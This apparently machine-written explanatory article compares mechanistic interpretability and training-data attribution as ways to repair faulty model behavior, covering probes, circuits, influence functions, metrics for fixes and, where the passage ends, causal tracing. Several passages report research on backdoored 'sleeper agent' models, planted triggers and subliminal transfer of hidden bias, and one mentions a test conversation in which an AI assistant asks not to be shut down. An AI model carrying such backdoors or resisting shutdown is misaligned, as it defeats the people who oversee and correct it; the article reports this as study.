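# Mechanistic explanations and training-data attribution as guides to fixing model behavior

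## Two kinds of explanation and what counts as a fix

When an AI model misbehaves, its developers can look for the cause inside the model or in the data that trained it. Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations that produce a neural network's behavior. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to that behavior. Researchers in both fields hope to repair models as well as explain them, and the repairs differ greatly in the resources they require and in their effects on the model's other behavior.

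Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, compares the two approaches in an invented parable. Alice, an expert in mechanistic interpretability, studies an image classifier that labels photographs of Black people as gorillas. She finds neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and she publishes her account with five kinds of evidence. But when another researcher edits the model based on her account, it mistakes many gorillas for humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks through the training images, sees that hardly any show Black people, and proposes retraining the model on a more representative set. This mostly fixes the problem without causing new ones.

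Alice and Bob are fictional, and Bob succeeds because Casper wrote it that way, but the failure behind the story was real. In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google's new Photos app had labeled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. A Google executive promised longer-term work that would include "better recognition of dark-skinned faces", according to BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. The verified change is that Google blocked the word. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported that searches of a collection of 40,000 images returned no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". A spokesperson confirmed that Google had censored the gorilla label after the incident and was now blocking the other three terms too. In a similar test, The New York Times' *Google's Photo App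 Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) found that searches for baboons and orangutans also failed, though both had still turned up in 2018.

Two former Google employees told The New York Times that the company had put too few photos of Black people into its training data, which agrees with Bob's diagnosis. It is harder to say whether his remedy would have worked. Google said it had diversified its image datasets, but it never restored the label, and nobody outside the company could see whether the new data had fixed the problem. Blocking the label required no explanation of either kind, and it removed every correct gorilla label along with the offensive ones. A Google spokesman defended the block by saying that the benefit of labeling apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". A fix based on an explanation should do better than this block.

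### Explanations from inside the network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them on. The weights, which training adjusts, determine how one list becomes the next. Each neuron corresponds to one number in a list. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers study patterns across many neurons as well as what each neuron responds to.

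Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as a structure in the space of possible activations that predicts a concept's presence and causally affects how the model expresses that concept. This causal effect makes a feature useful for repairs, since turning the feature up or down should change the behavior. A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

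The structure is often a direction, meaning a vector in activation space. To find a direction for refusal, for instance, researchers run a model on prompts that it refuses and on matched prompts that it answers. They then average the activations within each group and subtract one average from the other. Researchers can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activations, and use its weights as the direction.

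An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model with a planted backdoor that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. Simple linear probes detected the triggered state with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. The probes would make an excellent alarm, but an engineer who wanted to remove the backdoor would still not know which computation to change.

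To describe a circuit is to make a much larger claim, that a set of connected components together carries out a behavior, and to explain what passes between them. A standard example involves attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text. If the input is A B C A B, one head records at each position which token (a word or piece of a word) came just before. A later head uses those records to find what followed B last time, and it raises the probability of C. Researchers can test such an account piece by piece through ablation, which means setting a component's output to zero or to its average value. If they ablate the earlier head, the later one should no longer be able to find what followed B.

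Much of the work called "mechanistic" stops at finding a direction in the model's activations. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that reliably turns refusal on or off may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal, and that adding it may produce the desired behavior through unintended pathways. They are also cautious about localization, the search for the components or weights responsible for a behavior or fact. Large networks tend to store the same information in several places, so a component with a strong effect may still be a small part of the mechanism. They would not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability.

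This affects what we can conclude from an experiment. If subtracting a direction fixes a fault, we have evidence that the direction has causal influence, but little evidence about whether anyone has worked out the mechanism. A failed subtraction gives us just as little evidence about what fixes a full circuit would have made possible.

### Explanations from the training data

Training-data attribution scores each training example by its influence on a particular output. The most literal method is to delete one example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Retraining for every example is infeasible for a large model, and *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats many later methods as efficient approximations of it. An influence function uses gradients to estimate how the trained model would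 change if an example counted for slightly more or less. A datamodel is a simple function that predicts a model's output from the list of examples in its training set. Researchers fit it to the results of many training runs on different subsets.

Other methods only search the training data. OLMoTrace, for example, finds stretches of a model's output that occur word for word in a corpus of trillions of tokens. It works well for memorized text and poorly for answers that combine many sources.

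Researchers can also have another language model, called an LLM judge, score every training example against a written rubric, such as "rate from 1 to 10 how much this answer flatters the user". This is easy to set up, but the judge doesn't examine the model being repaired. Its scores measure how much an example resembles the bad behavior, which may not match how much the example contributed to it. Subliminal learning is an extreme case, which Barez and colleagues include among the hazards of repairing data. A student model can pick up a hidden bias from another model by training on number sequences that the other model wrote, which no rubric about bias would flag.

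Bob instead noticed which photographs were missing from the training set. A method that scores training examples can't score photographs that nobody collected, and this kind of gap may be easier to find by simply counting who appears in the data.

Mechanistic explanation and training-data attribution have separate literatures but similar methods. Zhang and colleagues show that both rely on removing something and observing the output, on gradients that approximate the removal, or on linear models that predict its effect. Ablating an attention head corresponds to leaving out a training example. Researchers can check the scores from either kind of method by comparing them with the effect of actually removing the component or example. This takes little compute for a component, which they can switch off while the model runs, but a lot for an example, because they have to train the model again.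 Definitions of interpretability vary. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, count influence functions as interpretability, while Barez and colleagues regard data attribution as a complement to mechanistic methods and generally not one of them.

For a language model, it also matters which training data one inspects. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text from an enormous corpus, and developers then train it further on much smaller datasets. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the data are example answers for the model to imitate. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they are pairs of answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model favor the accepted answer over the rejected one. A flattering answer in an SFT set teaches the model to flatter, but in a DPO set it does so only if it is the accepted answer, so one has to inspect the whole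 pair.

### From explanation to repair

If a chatbot praises bad work, someone who has found a component behind the praise can ablate it permanently or edit the weights, changing the stored numbers so that the component computes something different. Weight editing is the usual way to correct a wrong fact. Someone who has found a direction can steer, which means adding it to the activations or subtracting it from them every time the model runs, at a strength they choose. Steering doesn't change the weights, so it is easy to undo. None of these repairs requires the developer to repeat the original training, but they all require access to the model's internals, which only the developer has for most commercial models.

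A developer who has found the responsible examples can remove them, correct their labels, rewrite the answers or give them less weight. In a DPO set, the developer can swap the accepted and rejected answers. The developer can also add examples, as Bob did. The model then has to be trained again, and the cost depends on the stage where the fault arose. Fixing a fault from pretraining may mean repeating the most expensive part of training, whereas fixing one from a few thousand fine-tuning examples means repeating only the last and much cheaper part, provided that the developer kept the model from before fine-tuning.

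Careful data selection can also improve performance. Orgad and colleagues cite a robot-learning study by Agia and colleagues (2025), who used influence functions to find harmful demonstrations and reached state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data. However, improving performance is a different task from removing one particular bad behavior.

Fixing a model by changing its training data can also have unexpected effects. In one setting that Barez and colleagues review, deleting some personal information from a training set could make a model memorize more of the personal information that remained, because whether a model memorizes a sequence depends on which similar sequences it has seen.

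An explanation of one kind can also guide a repair of the other. For example, a researcher might use a direction inside the model to find suspicious training examples and then filter them out. If the fix works, the explanation and the repair both contributed, and separating their effects requires an experiment that compares several combinations of the two.

### Measuring a repair

The fix rate is the share of an unwanted behavior that a repair removes on held-out prompts, meaning prompts that played no part in finding or tuning the repair:

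$$\text{fix rate} = \frac{\text{rate before} - \text{rate after}}{\text{rate before}}$$

Suppose the chatbot praises bad work on 80 of 200 held-out prompts (40%) before the repair and on 20 of them (10%) after it. The fix rate is (40 − 10) / 40 = 75%. A repair that makes the behavior more common has a negative fix rate. The fix rate means little when the behavior was already rare before the repair. A drop from 4 prompts to 2, for example, is a fix rate of 50% but could easily be luck.

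A high fix rate does not by itself show that the explanation helped. Suppose a repair deletes the 1,000 training examples with the highest attribution scores and trains the model again, which is a retraining test. The comparison is a random-removal baseline, which deletes 1,000 random examples instead. If the baseline leaves the chatbot praising bad work on 72 prompts, its fix rate is 10%, and most of the improvement came from using the scores to choose examples. If it leaves 24, its fix rate is 70%, and deleting almost any 1,000 examples would have worked. For repairs inside the network, the comparison is a random component of equal size or a random direction of equal length.

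A tougher comparison is with what an engineer would have tried without any explanation, such as adding a line to the prompt or ordinary fine-tuning. Orgad and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers too often compare their methods only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve". They cite AxBench, a benchmark where prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at changing a model's behavior.

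A fix should also be judged by the damage it does to other behavior. A chatbot that refuses every request never praises bad work, so its fix rate is 100%. Google's block on the word "gorilla" was a repair of this sort. General ability tests catch the worst damage, but a repair is most likely to harm closely related behaviors, so tests should also check whether the chatbot still praises good work. Alice's edit failed in this way, by moving the errors from humans to gorillas. For classifiers, researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the classifier performs worst, because a good average can hide a group for which the model hardly works.

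A fix may also work only on prompts worded like those used to develop it. Held-out prompts from the same template will not reveal this, so a fair test includes new wordings and, ideally, new situations. Barez and colleagues warn that steering is brittle in this way because a direction that works for one task or model may not work for another.

The most demanding test is relearning, in which a researcher trains the repaired model a little further and checks whether the behavior returns. If it returns after a handful of examples, the repair probably suppressed the behavior without removing what produced it. Barez and colleagues draw this contrast for dangerous biological knowledge. Language models with 6.9 billion parameters that never saw the relevant documents did not acquire the knowledge, and adversarial fine-tuning had difficulty bringing it out, while methods that unlearn it after training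 may only hide it. Relearning matters most when a model's weights are public, because anyone can fine-tune it. The risk is milder when only the developer can train the model, though the next routine update might still undo the repair by accident.

LLM judges complicate all of these measurements because researchers use them both to select training examples and to score the repaired model's answers. If the same judge uses the same rubric for both, part of the fix rate may reflect that judge's biases. Human ratings on a sample, or a second judge with a different rubric, would expose the problem.

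### The actionability standard

Orgad and colleagues want interpretability research in general to face tests like these. They call work actionable if its insights guide decisions toward some goal outside interpretability, such as a safer or more accurate model, and they grade it on concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a remark that the findings "could inform safety research" to an exact procedure. Validation is the evidence that the action helps, from an untested suggestion to a systematic evaluation.

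Research that ranks low on both dimensions can still lead to practical methods. A 2021 study that described certain layers of a language model as a kind of key-value memory recommended no particular action, and Orgad and colleagues rank it low on both. Later researchers used that idea to build methods for editing facts, which rank high on both. The standard therefore leaves room for exploratory research, but it makes it harder for a paper to claim the prestige of a practical goal without showing any progress toward it. This seems to be fairly common. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer judged the work insufficiently actionable in 21.8% of the submissions.

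By this standard, Alice's account was concrete enough, since a colleague could turn it into an edit. Her five kinds of evidence all supported the explanation, but none tested the repair, so the first real validation was the edit itself, which failed.

Orgad and colleagues nonetheless make a case for repairs like the one Alice's colleague tried. Retraining a flawed model is expensive and may introduce new faults. If researchers can identify the components responsible for a behavior, they can change only those, which would let developers fix bugs, update policies and respond quickly to new failures. Orgad and colleagues describe such targeted interventions as "not yet fully practical" but count them among the field's most actionable results.

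The argument from cost is convincing for a fault that goes back to pretraining, since nobody would repeat months of training to correct one outdated fact. It is weaker for a fault that came from a small fine-tuning set, where retraining may be affordable. A "surgical" fix leaves everything else intact only if the responsible components do little else and no other part of the network takes over their function once they are removed, which researchers call the hydra effect. Barez and colleagues conclude that even a correctly identified and causally tested mechanism does not guarantee control over the behavior. Orgad and colleagues concede that practitioners will want decisive evidence that interpretability methods beat the alternatives with little extra effort, and that for many lines of research this evidence does not yet exist.

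## What the mathematics of each method promises

Researchers could in principle test every component by ablation and every training example by retraining, but a large model has far too many of both, so they mostly compute estimates. An estimate may be far from what the experiment would have shown, and even the experiment's result may be a poor guide to a repair. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) recommends keeping the target of an attribution method separate from the approximation it uses, which is also useful when studying circuits.

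### The effect of a component

Suppose a language model has to continue "The teacher", and let $m$ be its preference for "are" over "is", which is the log probability of the first word minus that of the second. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use this case to define the effect of a single neuron with activation $a$. They run the model on "The teacher" but replace $a$ with $a'$, the value that the neuron takes on "The teachers". The change in $m$ is the neuron's indirect effect:

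$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid \text{do}(a = a')) - m(x)$$

Here "do" means that the researcher sets the activation by hand and lets the rest of the network run as usual. This experiment is activation patching, and ablation is a special case.

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, using two forward passes through the network and one backward pass:

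$$\text{IE} \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a' - a)$$

The gradient $\nabla_a m$ gives the slope of $m$ for a tiny change in $a$. The estimate assumes that this slope stays the same between $a$ and $a'$, so it is wrong if the slope changes. Zhang and Wang (2026) show in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that the error is mostly a second-order term, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H_a \delta$, where $\delta = a' - a$ and $H_a$ holds the second derivatives of $m$ with respect to $a$. They trace most of this curvature to the layers after the component, so inspecting the component itself does not reveal whether its score is reliable.

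Zhang and Wang measured attribution patching's error on the five most important components in fourteen combinations of model and task, and it ranged from 7% to 69%. In GPT-2, one attention head had the seventh-largest real effect, but attribution patching underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. Someone who chose the top 20 heads by this estimate for a repair would have missed it. They can compute the second-order term with one more backward pass, and adding it cut the error from 7.4% to 0.6% on one number-comparison task. It helped much less with factual recall, where the error stayed above 35% in every model they tested. In one case the correction overshot and doubled the error, until they split the change into smaller steps.

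Earlier work had found similar problems. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy compared the estimates for connections between components with the real effects. The correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were on average about twice as large as the real effects. In *AtP* (2024), János Kramár and colleagues describe two ways the method can miss an important component. Attention weights already close to 0 or 1 barely respond to a small change, so the slope is near zero even where a large change would matter. Positive and negative effects can also cancel out. Marks and colleagues, however, found the estimates accurate for SAE features in a 70-million-parameter model, except in the earliest layers, where they were too low.

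Researchers can rerun the exact experiment on a shortlist of the highest-scoring components. This removes components that scored too high, but it can't recover those that scored too low to make the list. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random groups of the low-scoring components to put a statistical bound on what the screening missed.

Even an exact indirect effect shows only how much the output changes when a particular activation is set to a particular value on the inputs tested. If the planned repair is a permanent ablation, measuring this effect is close to testing the repair directly. It is much weaker evidence for a weight edit. The neuron's activation depends on thousands of earlier weights, and editing later weights could change the output just as well. The indirect effect cannot be used to rank these edits by how well they would work or how much else they would damage.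 This limitation matters for causal tracing, which uses such interventions to find where a model stores a fact.

The result also depends on the replacement value. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that swapping a whole activation vector kept 90% of its effect with the attention weights frozen, whereas the off-route effect of a learned intervention ran largely through those weights. Two interventions at the same place can therefore work through different parts of the network.

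Backup behavior, or the hydra effect, causes a different problem. Consider a tiny network in which a second part fills in whatever the first part fails to supply:

$$y = a + \max(0,\, 1 - a)$$

With $a = 1$, the first part supplies the whole output and the backup supplies nothing, so $y = 1$. If we ablate $a$, the backup supplies 1 and $y$ stays at 1, so the indirect effect of $a$ is zero even though $a$ produced the entire output. Ablating only the backup also leaves $y$ at 1. Testing the parts one at a time therefore suggests that neither matters, but ablating both reduces $y$ to 0.

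Attribution patching makes the opposite mistake here. If $a$ is slightly above 1, the slope is 1, so the estimated effect of ablating $a$ is about −1. This correctly identifies the component that carries the output now, but wrongly predicts that removing it will change the output. Someone repairing the model needs to know the actual effect of removal, which is about zero. Testing components in pairs would expose the backup, but a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, and pairs may not be enough because there may be more than one backup.

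### The influence of an example

On the data side, the estimate comes from calculus. Training looks for the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimize the average loss over $N$ examples, $J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$. To find the influence of one example $z$, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, give it an adjustable extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) + \frac{\epsilon}{N} L(z, \theta)$$

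With $\epsilon = 0$ this is ordinary training. With $\epsilon = -1$ the extra term cancels the example's own share of the loss, so the example is gone. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \frac{\epsilon}{N} \nabla L(z, \theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

$$H \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \frac{1}{N} \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0$$

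where $H = \nabla^2 J(\theta^*)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Solving for $d\theta/d\epsilon$ and moving in a straight line from $\epsilon = 0$ to $\epsilon = -1$ gives the predicted effect of removing the example:

$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

By the chain rule, the effect on any output $f$ of the model is then

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N} \nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

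The last factor is the example's gradient, which shows how the example was pulling on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a movement, which is smaller where the average loss curves more steeply, because the other examples hold the parameters in place. Some researchers measure influence on a concept inside the model, but $f$ is usually the loss on a test query. A positive score then means that removing the example would raise that loss, so the example helped, though some papers use the opposite sign.

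The smallest possible model is a single number $\theta$. If it is fit to the data 0, 0, 0, 4 with the loss $(\theta - z)^2/2$, the best $\theta$ is the mean, 1. The second derivative of the loss is 1, so $H = 1$. The gradient for the example 4 is $1 - 4 = -3$, and the formula predicts that removing it will move $\theta$ by $-3/4 = -0.75$. The remaining numbers are all 0, so $\theta$ actually moves by −1. Each zero has a gradient of 1, so the formula predicts that removing two of them will move $\theta$ by $2/4 = +0.5$. The mean of 0 and 4 is 2, so $\theta$ actually moves by +1.

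The predicted changes have the right direction but are too small, even though the derivative is exact, because the formula uses the curvature from all four examples when only three or two remain. For this model, removing $k$ of $N$ examples always gives a prediction that is $(N - k)/N$ of the real change. If 1,000 examples were removed from a million, the prediction would be only 0.1% too small. The error matters when a repair deletes a large share of a small fine-tuning set.

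*Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) describes a more accurate method, the Newton step, which uses the Hessian of the remaining examples. It gives both answers exactly in the toy case because the loss is quadratic. However, it requires a new Hessian inversion for each group of examples to be removed. Rescaled influence functions correct each example separately and add up the results. They predict −1 for removing the 4, which is exact, and about +0.67 for removing the two zeros, which is closer to the correct +1 than +0.5 is.

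The problem is worse for neural networks, because the derivation requires a true minimum, where the loss curves upward in every direction. Networks rarely train to such a point. Their loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions, and the inverse Hessian then does not exist or makes no sense. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian. This stabilizes the calculation but changes the answer. In the toy case, $\lambda = 1$ would halve the prediction for the 4, from −0.75 to −0.375.

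In 2022, Juhan Bae and colleagues worked out what the practical formula approximates in a network. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that it comes closer to the result of starting from the finished model and raising the loss on the removed example, while keeping the outputs and weights near their old values. This local forgetting may differ a lot from training a new model that never saw the example.

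### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, too many to store, so researchers simplify it in stages. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the curvature that comes from the loss and drops the curvature of the network's outputs, which removes the downward-curving directions. A further simplification ignores interactions between layers and leaves one block per layer.

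K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) then replaces each block with two smaller matrices, one built from the activations that enter the layer and one from the gradients that arrive at its output. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has $10^{12}$ entries and the smaller matrices have $10^6$ each. K-FAC treats the activations and gradients as independent, which they aren't. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures how strongly the gradients vary along each one.

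Hong and colleagues tested how much these shortcuts matter in small networks that classify handwritten digits. They scored each method with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, researchers train new models on random subsets of the data and take the rank correlation between the method's predicted outputs and the real ones. Each setting required about 5,000 training runs. Better approximations generally scored higher, with the full Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix ahead, followed by the layer blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

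Which approximation lowered LDS the most depended on how long the network had trained. Switching to the Gauss-Newton matrix accounted for about 72% of the total loss of LDS between the full Hessian and K-FAC after 10 passes through the data, but about 5% after 1,000 passes. This suggests extra caution with models that stop training early, though nobody can repeat the comparison on a large language model because computing the full Hessian is infeasible.

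### Datamodels and TRAK

Datamodels avoid the Hessian, because researchers fit them to real training runs. The usual datamodel is a linear function of which examples are in the training subset $S$:

$$\hat{f}(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i$$

The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the influence of example $i$. Fitting the coefficients requires no assumption about convergence, but a great many training runs.

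A datamodel also describes training sets of a particular size. There are six ways to choose two of the four numbers 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the fitted mean is 2 if the 4 is chosen and 0 if it isn't. A datamodel with a coefficient of 2 for the 4 and 0 for everything else predicts all six means perfectly, but for the full set of four it predicts 2, and the actual mean is 1.

TRAK aims for similar predictions from only a small number of trained models, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, note in their review. It treats the network as if it were linear near its trained parameters, so that each example's gradient can serve as a list of features. A random projection shrinks the gradients to a manageable length. The problem then looks like logistic regression, for which statisticians have long had a good approximation to leaving out one example. For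 one trained model, the score of example $z$ for query $q$ is

$$\phi(q)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi(z)\,(1 - p_z)$$

where $\phi$ is the projected gradient of the log-odds of the correct answer, the rows of $\Phi$ are these gradients for all the training examples, and $p_z$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for $z$. The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ plays the part of the Hessian. Because of the last factor, an example that the model already predicts with near certainty scores close to zero.

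### Do the estimates work for language models?

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to compute influence functions for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found it about as accurate as an older, much slower iterative method. One of their queries was a conversation in which an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 training passages shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay.

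This was a striking result about how models generalize, but it did not test repairs. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the local-forgetting target and warned that influence functions match the results of real retraining poorly. They searched only part of the pretraining data, covered only some of each model's layers, and studied pretrained models before fine-tuning.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tried something closer to a repair. They fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral models of about 7 billion parameters on a mixture of 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones. The harmful examples clearly caused the fault, since Llama-2 complied with 0.48% of harmful test prompts after training on harmless data alone and 90.48% after training on the mixture.

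Influence methods mostly failed to pick out the harmful training examples. On Llama-2, the top-scoring example was harmful at most 7.3% of the time, compared with 8% for random choice. On Mistral, the best figure was 21.2%. RepSim, a much simpler method that compares the model's internal representations of the query and of each training example, reached 97.7% on Llama-2 and 96.0% on Mistral.

RepSim's lead over the influence methods is smaller when the goal is to find every harmful example. Among the 20 examples that RepSim ranked highest for Mistral, only about 3 were harmful, compared with about 2 for the influence methods, so deleting either set would have left most of the harmful examples in place. The influence methods did well in some other settings, such as matching arithmetic problems of the same type, where they were 94% to 99% accurate. Their accuracy fell to between 16% and 52%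 when Li and colleagues planted backdoors with several different triggers.

Li and colleagues give three reasons for the poor results. The first is error in approximating the inverse Hessian. They argue that damping makes the inverse almost proportional to the identity matrix, so the method just compares gradients. Their results fit this explanation, since an influence method with a Hessian and one without often had nearly identical scores. But the mathematical argument is weaker than it looks, because the approximation holds only when the damping is large compared with the curvature. The loss can still curve steeply in a few directions, and the training gradients may lie in those directions.

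Another reason is that fine-tuning may never settle at a minimum, which the derivation requires. The reason they consider most fundamental is that changes in parameters don't track changes in behavior. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama-2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but had completely different effects on its safety. However, distance ignores direction, which the influence formula takes into account by multiplying the parameter change by the query's gradient. A fairer objection is that the loss on one query may be a poor measure of a broad behavior such as compliance with harmful requests.

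Later work suggests that some of these failures come from choices researchers can change. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents the model had learned each one from. When each fact appeared in a single document, TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents and EK-FAC about 70%. When each fact appeared in 50 documents, TRAK recovered less than 10% of them and EK-FAC 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the query reduced TRAK's recovery rate to nearly zero.

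Part of the cause was the standard training loss. Its gradient shrinks by the factor $1 - p$, as in TRAK's formula, so the words that state a fact contribute almost nothing to the score once the model has learned them well. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. In one hard setting, the recall of a plain comparison of gradients rose from 1% to 100%.

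RepSim did poorly throughout this benchmark, despite its near-perfect accuracy in Li and colleagues' tests. A likely explanation is that Li and colleagues were looking for examples of a certain type, such as harmful requests, and examples of the same type tend to have similar representations. Yu and colleagues were looking for the documents behind one particular fact, among many documents of the same type. Keyword search worked well for them because each fact had its own distinctive words. Removing a broad behavior is closer to Li and colleagues' task, while removing a single false claim is closer to Yu and colleagues'.

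Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on pretraining. They removed every sentence they could find with a particular grammatical construction, retrained the model to confirm that it had learned the construction from those sentences, and then checked whether influence scores had ranked them highly. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the construction. The figure was at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself", where keyword search scored 100%, and at most 35% for facts.

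Many of the apparent misses were relevant in some way. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". K-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods tested, and the method with no curvature correction was the weakest, so the Hessian seems worth approximating. Facts were also hard to isolate, since removing the sentences that supported them lowered the models' accuracy on those facts by less than 4 percentage points.

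The largest improvement in accuracy comes from differentiating through the training run. *MAGIC* (2025), by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, computes the exact influence function this way and predicts almost exactly how a model's outputs change when its training data changes. It relies on the metagradient, which is the derivative of a model's output with respect to the weight of every training example. One metagradient is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset of the training data, as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains, but each query needs its own metagradient.

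For a run of $T$ steps, the computation takes the equivalent of $T + T \log T$ training steps, according to *MathaMAGICal* (2026). With logarithms to base 2, that is about 11,000 steps for a run of 1,000, which is practical for a small fine-tuning set but infeasible for pretraining. Even the exact influence function is a derivative, so it would still predict −0.75 in the toy case.

The initial weights and the order of the examples in a training run are random. *MAGIC* holds both fixed and predicts what the same run would have produced with different data. Most methods instead predict the average over new runs, which is what matters to a developer who retrains from scratch.

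*f-INE* (2025) found that just shuffling the training data made the scores from influence functions, TRAK and a third method inconsistent. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, respond by predicting how the data affect the whole distribution of outcomes across training runs. An example might leave the average behavior unchanged but make bad runs more common, which a developer who tests only one retrained model could miss. They also use this framework to derive influence functions without assuming that the loss is convex, as the textbook derivation does.

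The choice of method can affect the ranking as much as chance does. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. Methods based on gradients, internal representations, text embeddings and word overlap mostly ranked the same training data differently. When they used one method's scores to predict which of two examples a method from another family would rank higher, the predictions were usually right less than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did not retrain any models to see which method was right. But at most one of several conflicting rankings can correctly order the examples by their effect on retraining, so a list of "responsible" examples from a single method is best treated as a set of candidates.

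### "If this part were silent" and "if this example had been absent"

Silencing a component changes how the trained network processes particular inputs, whereas leaving out a training example changes the training itself and may alter every weight.

Suppose the single-number model learns from the data 1, 1, 1, 5, where the 5 is a mistake. The fitted $\theta$ is 2. Silencing $\theta$ gives 0, which also erases what the model learned from the three good examples, while leaving out the 5 gives 1, the right answer. Silencing fails here because the model's only parameter combines the effects of the good and bad examples. A large network may have a component that contributes only to the fault, and silencing it would do no harm. Deleting a bad example, however, can remove something useful that the model learned from it.

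Both methods can fail when documents or components are redundant. If 50 documents contain the same false claim, the true effect of leaving out any one of them is near zero, just as it is for $a$ and its backup. The sum of those 50 effects would badly underestimate the effect of removing all the documents. The relevant experiment for a repair is to remove the whole group at once, but a method that scores documents or components one at a time may never identify that group.

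Attribution by removal is a better guide to deleting examples and retraining than to other changes to the data, just as activation patching is a better guide to an ablation than to a weight edit. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing a document, reweighting it and replacing a mixture of data are separate counterfactuals, and that an estimate for one doesn't justify another. For example, swapping the accepted and rejected answers in a DPO pair that favors flattery removes a push toward flattery and adds a push against it. The influence score of the original pair covers only the removal, so predicting the effect of the swap also requires the gradient of the reversed pair, which was never in the training set.

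## Fact editing: does finding the place help change it?

Researchers have tested mechanistic repair more thoroughly on wrong facts than on almost any other fault. A wrong fact is narrow, and the right answer is easy to check. Researchers can also edit thousands of facts separately and test whether an edit works better where an explanation locates the fact.

### Causal tracing and the edit it motivated

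Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find where a language model recalls a fact. It compares three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. In the clean run, the researcher records the hidden state (the list of activations) at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
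3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but puts back one hidden state from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried information about the answer.

The tracing effect is often given as a fraction of the lost probability:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. A state that brought it back up to 46.2% would have a tracing effect of 0.5.

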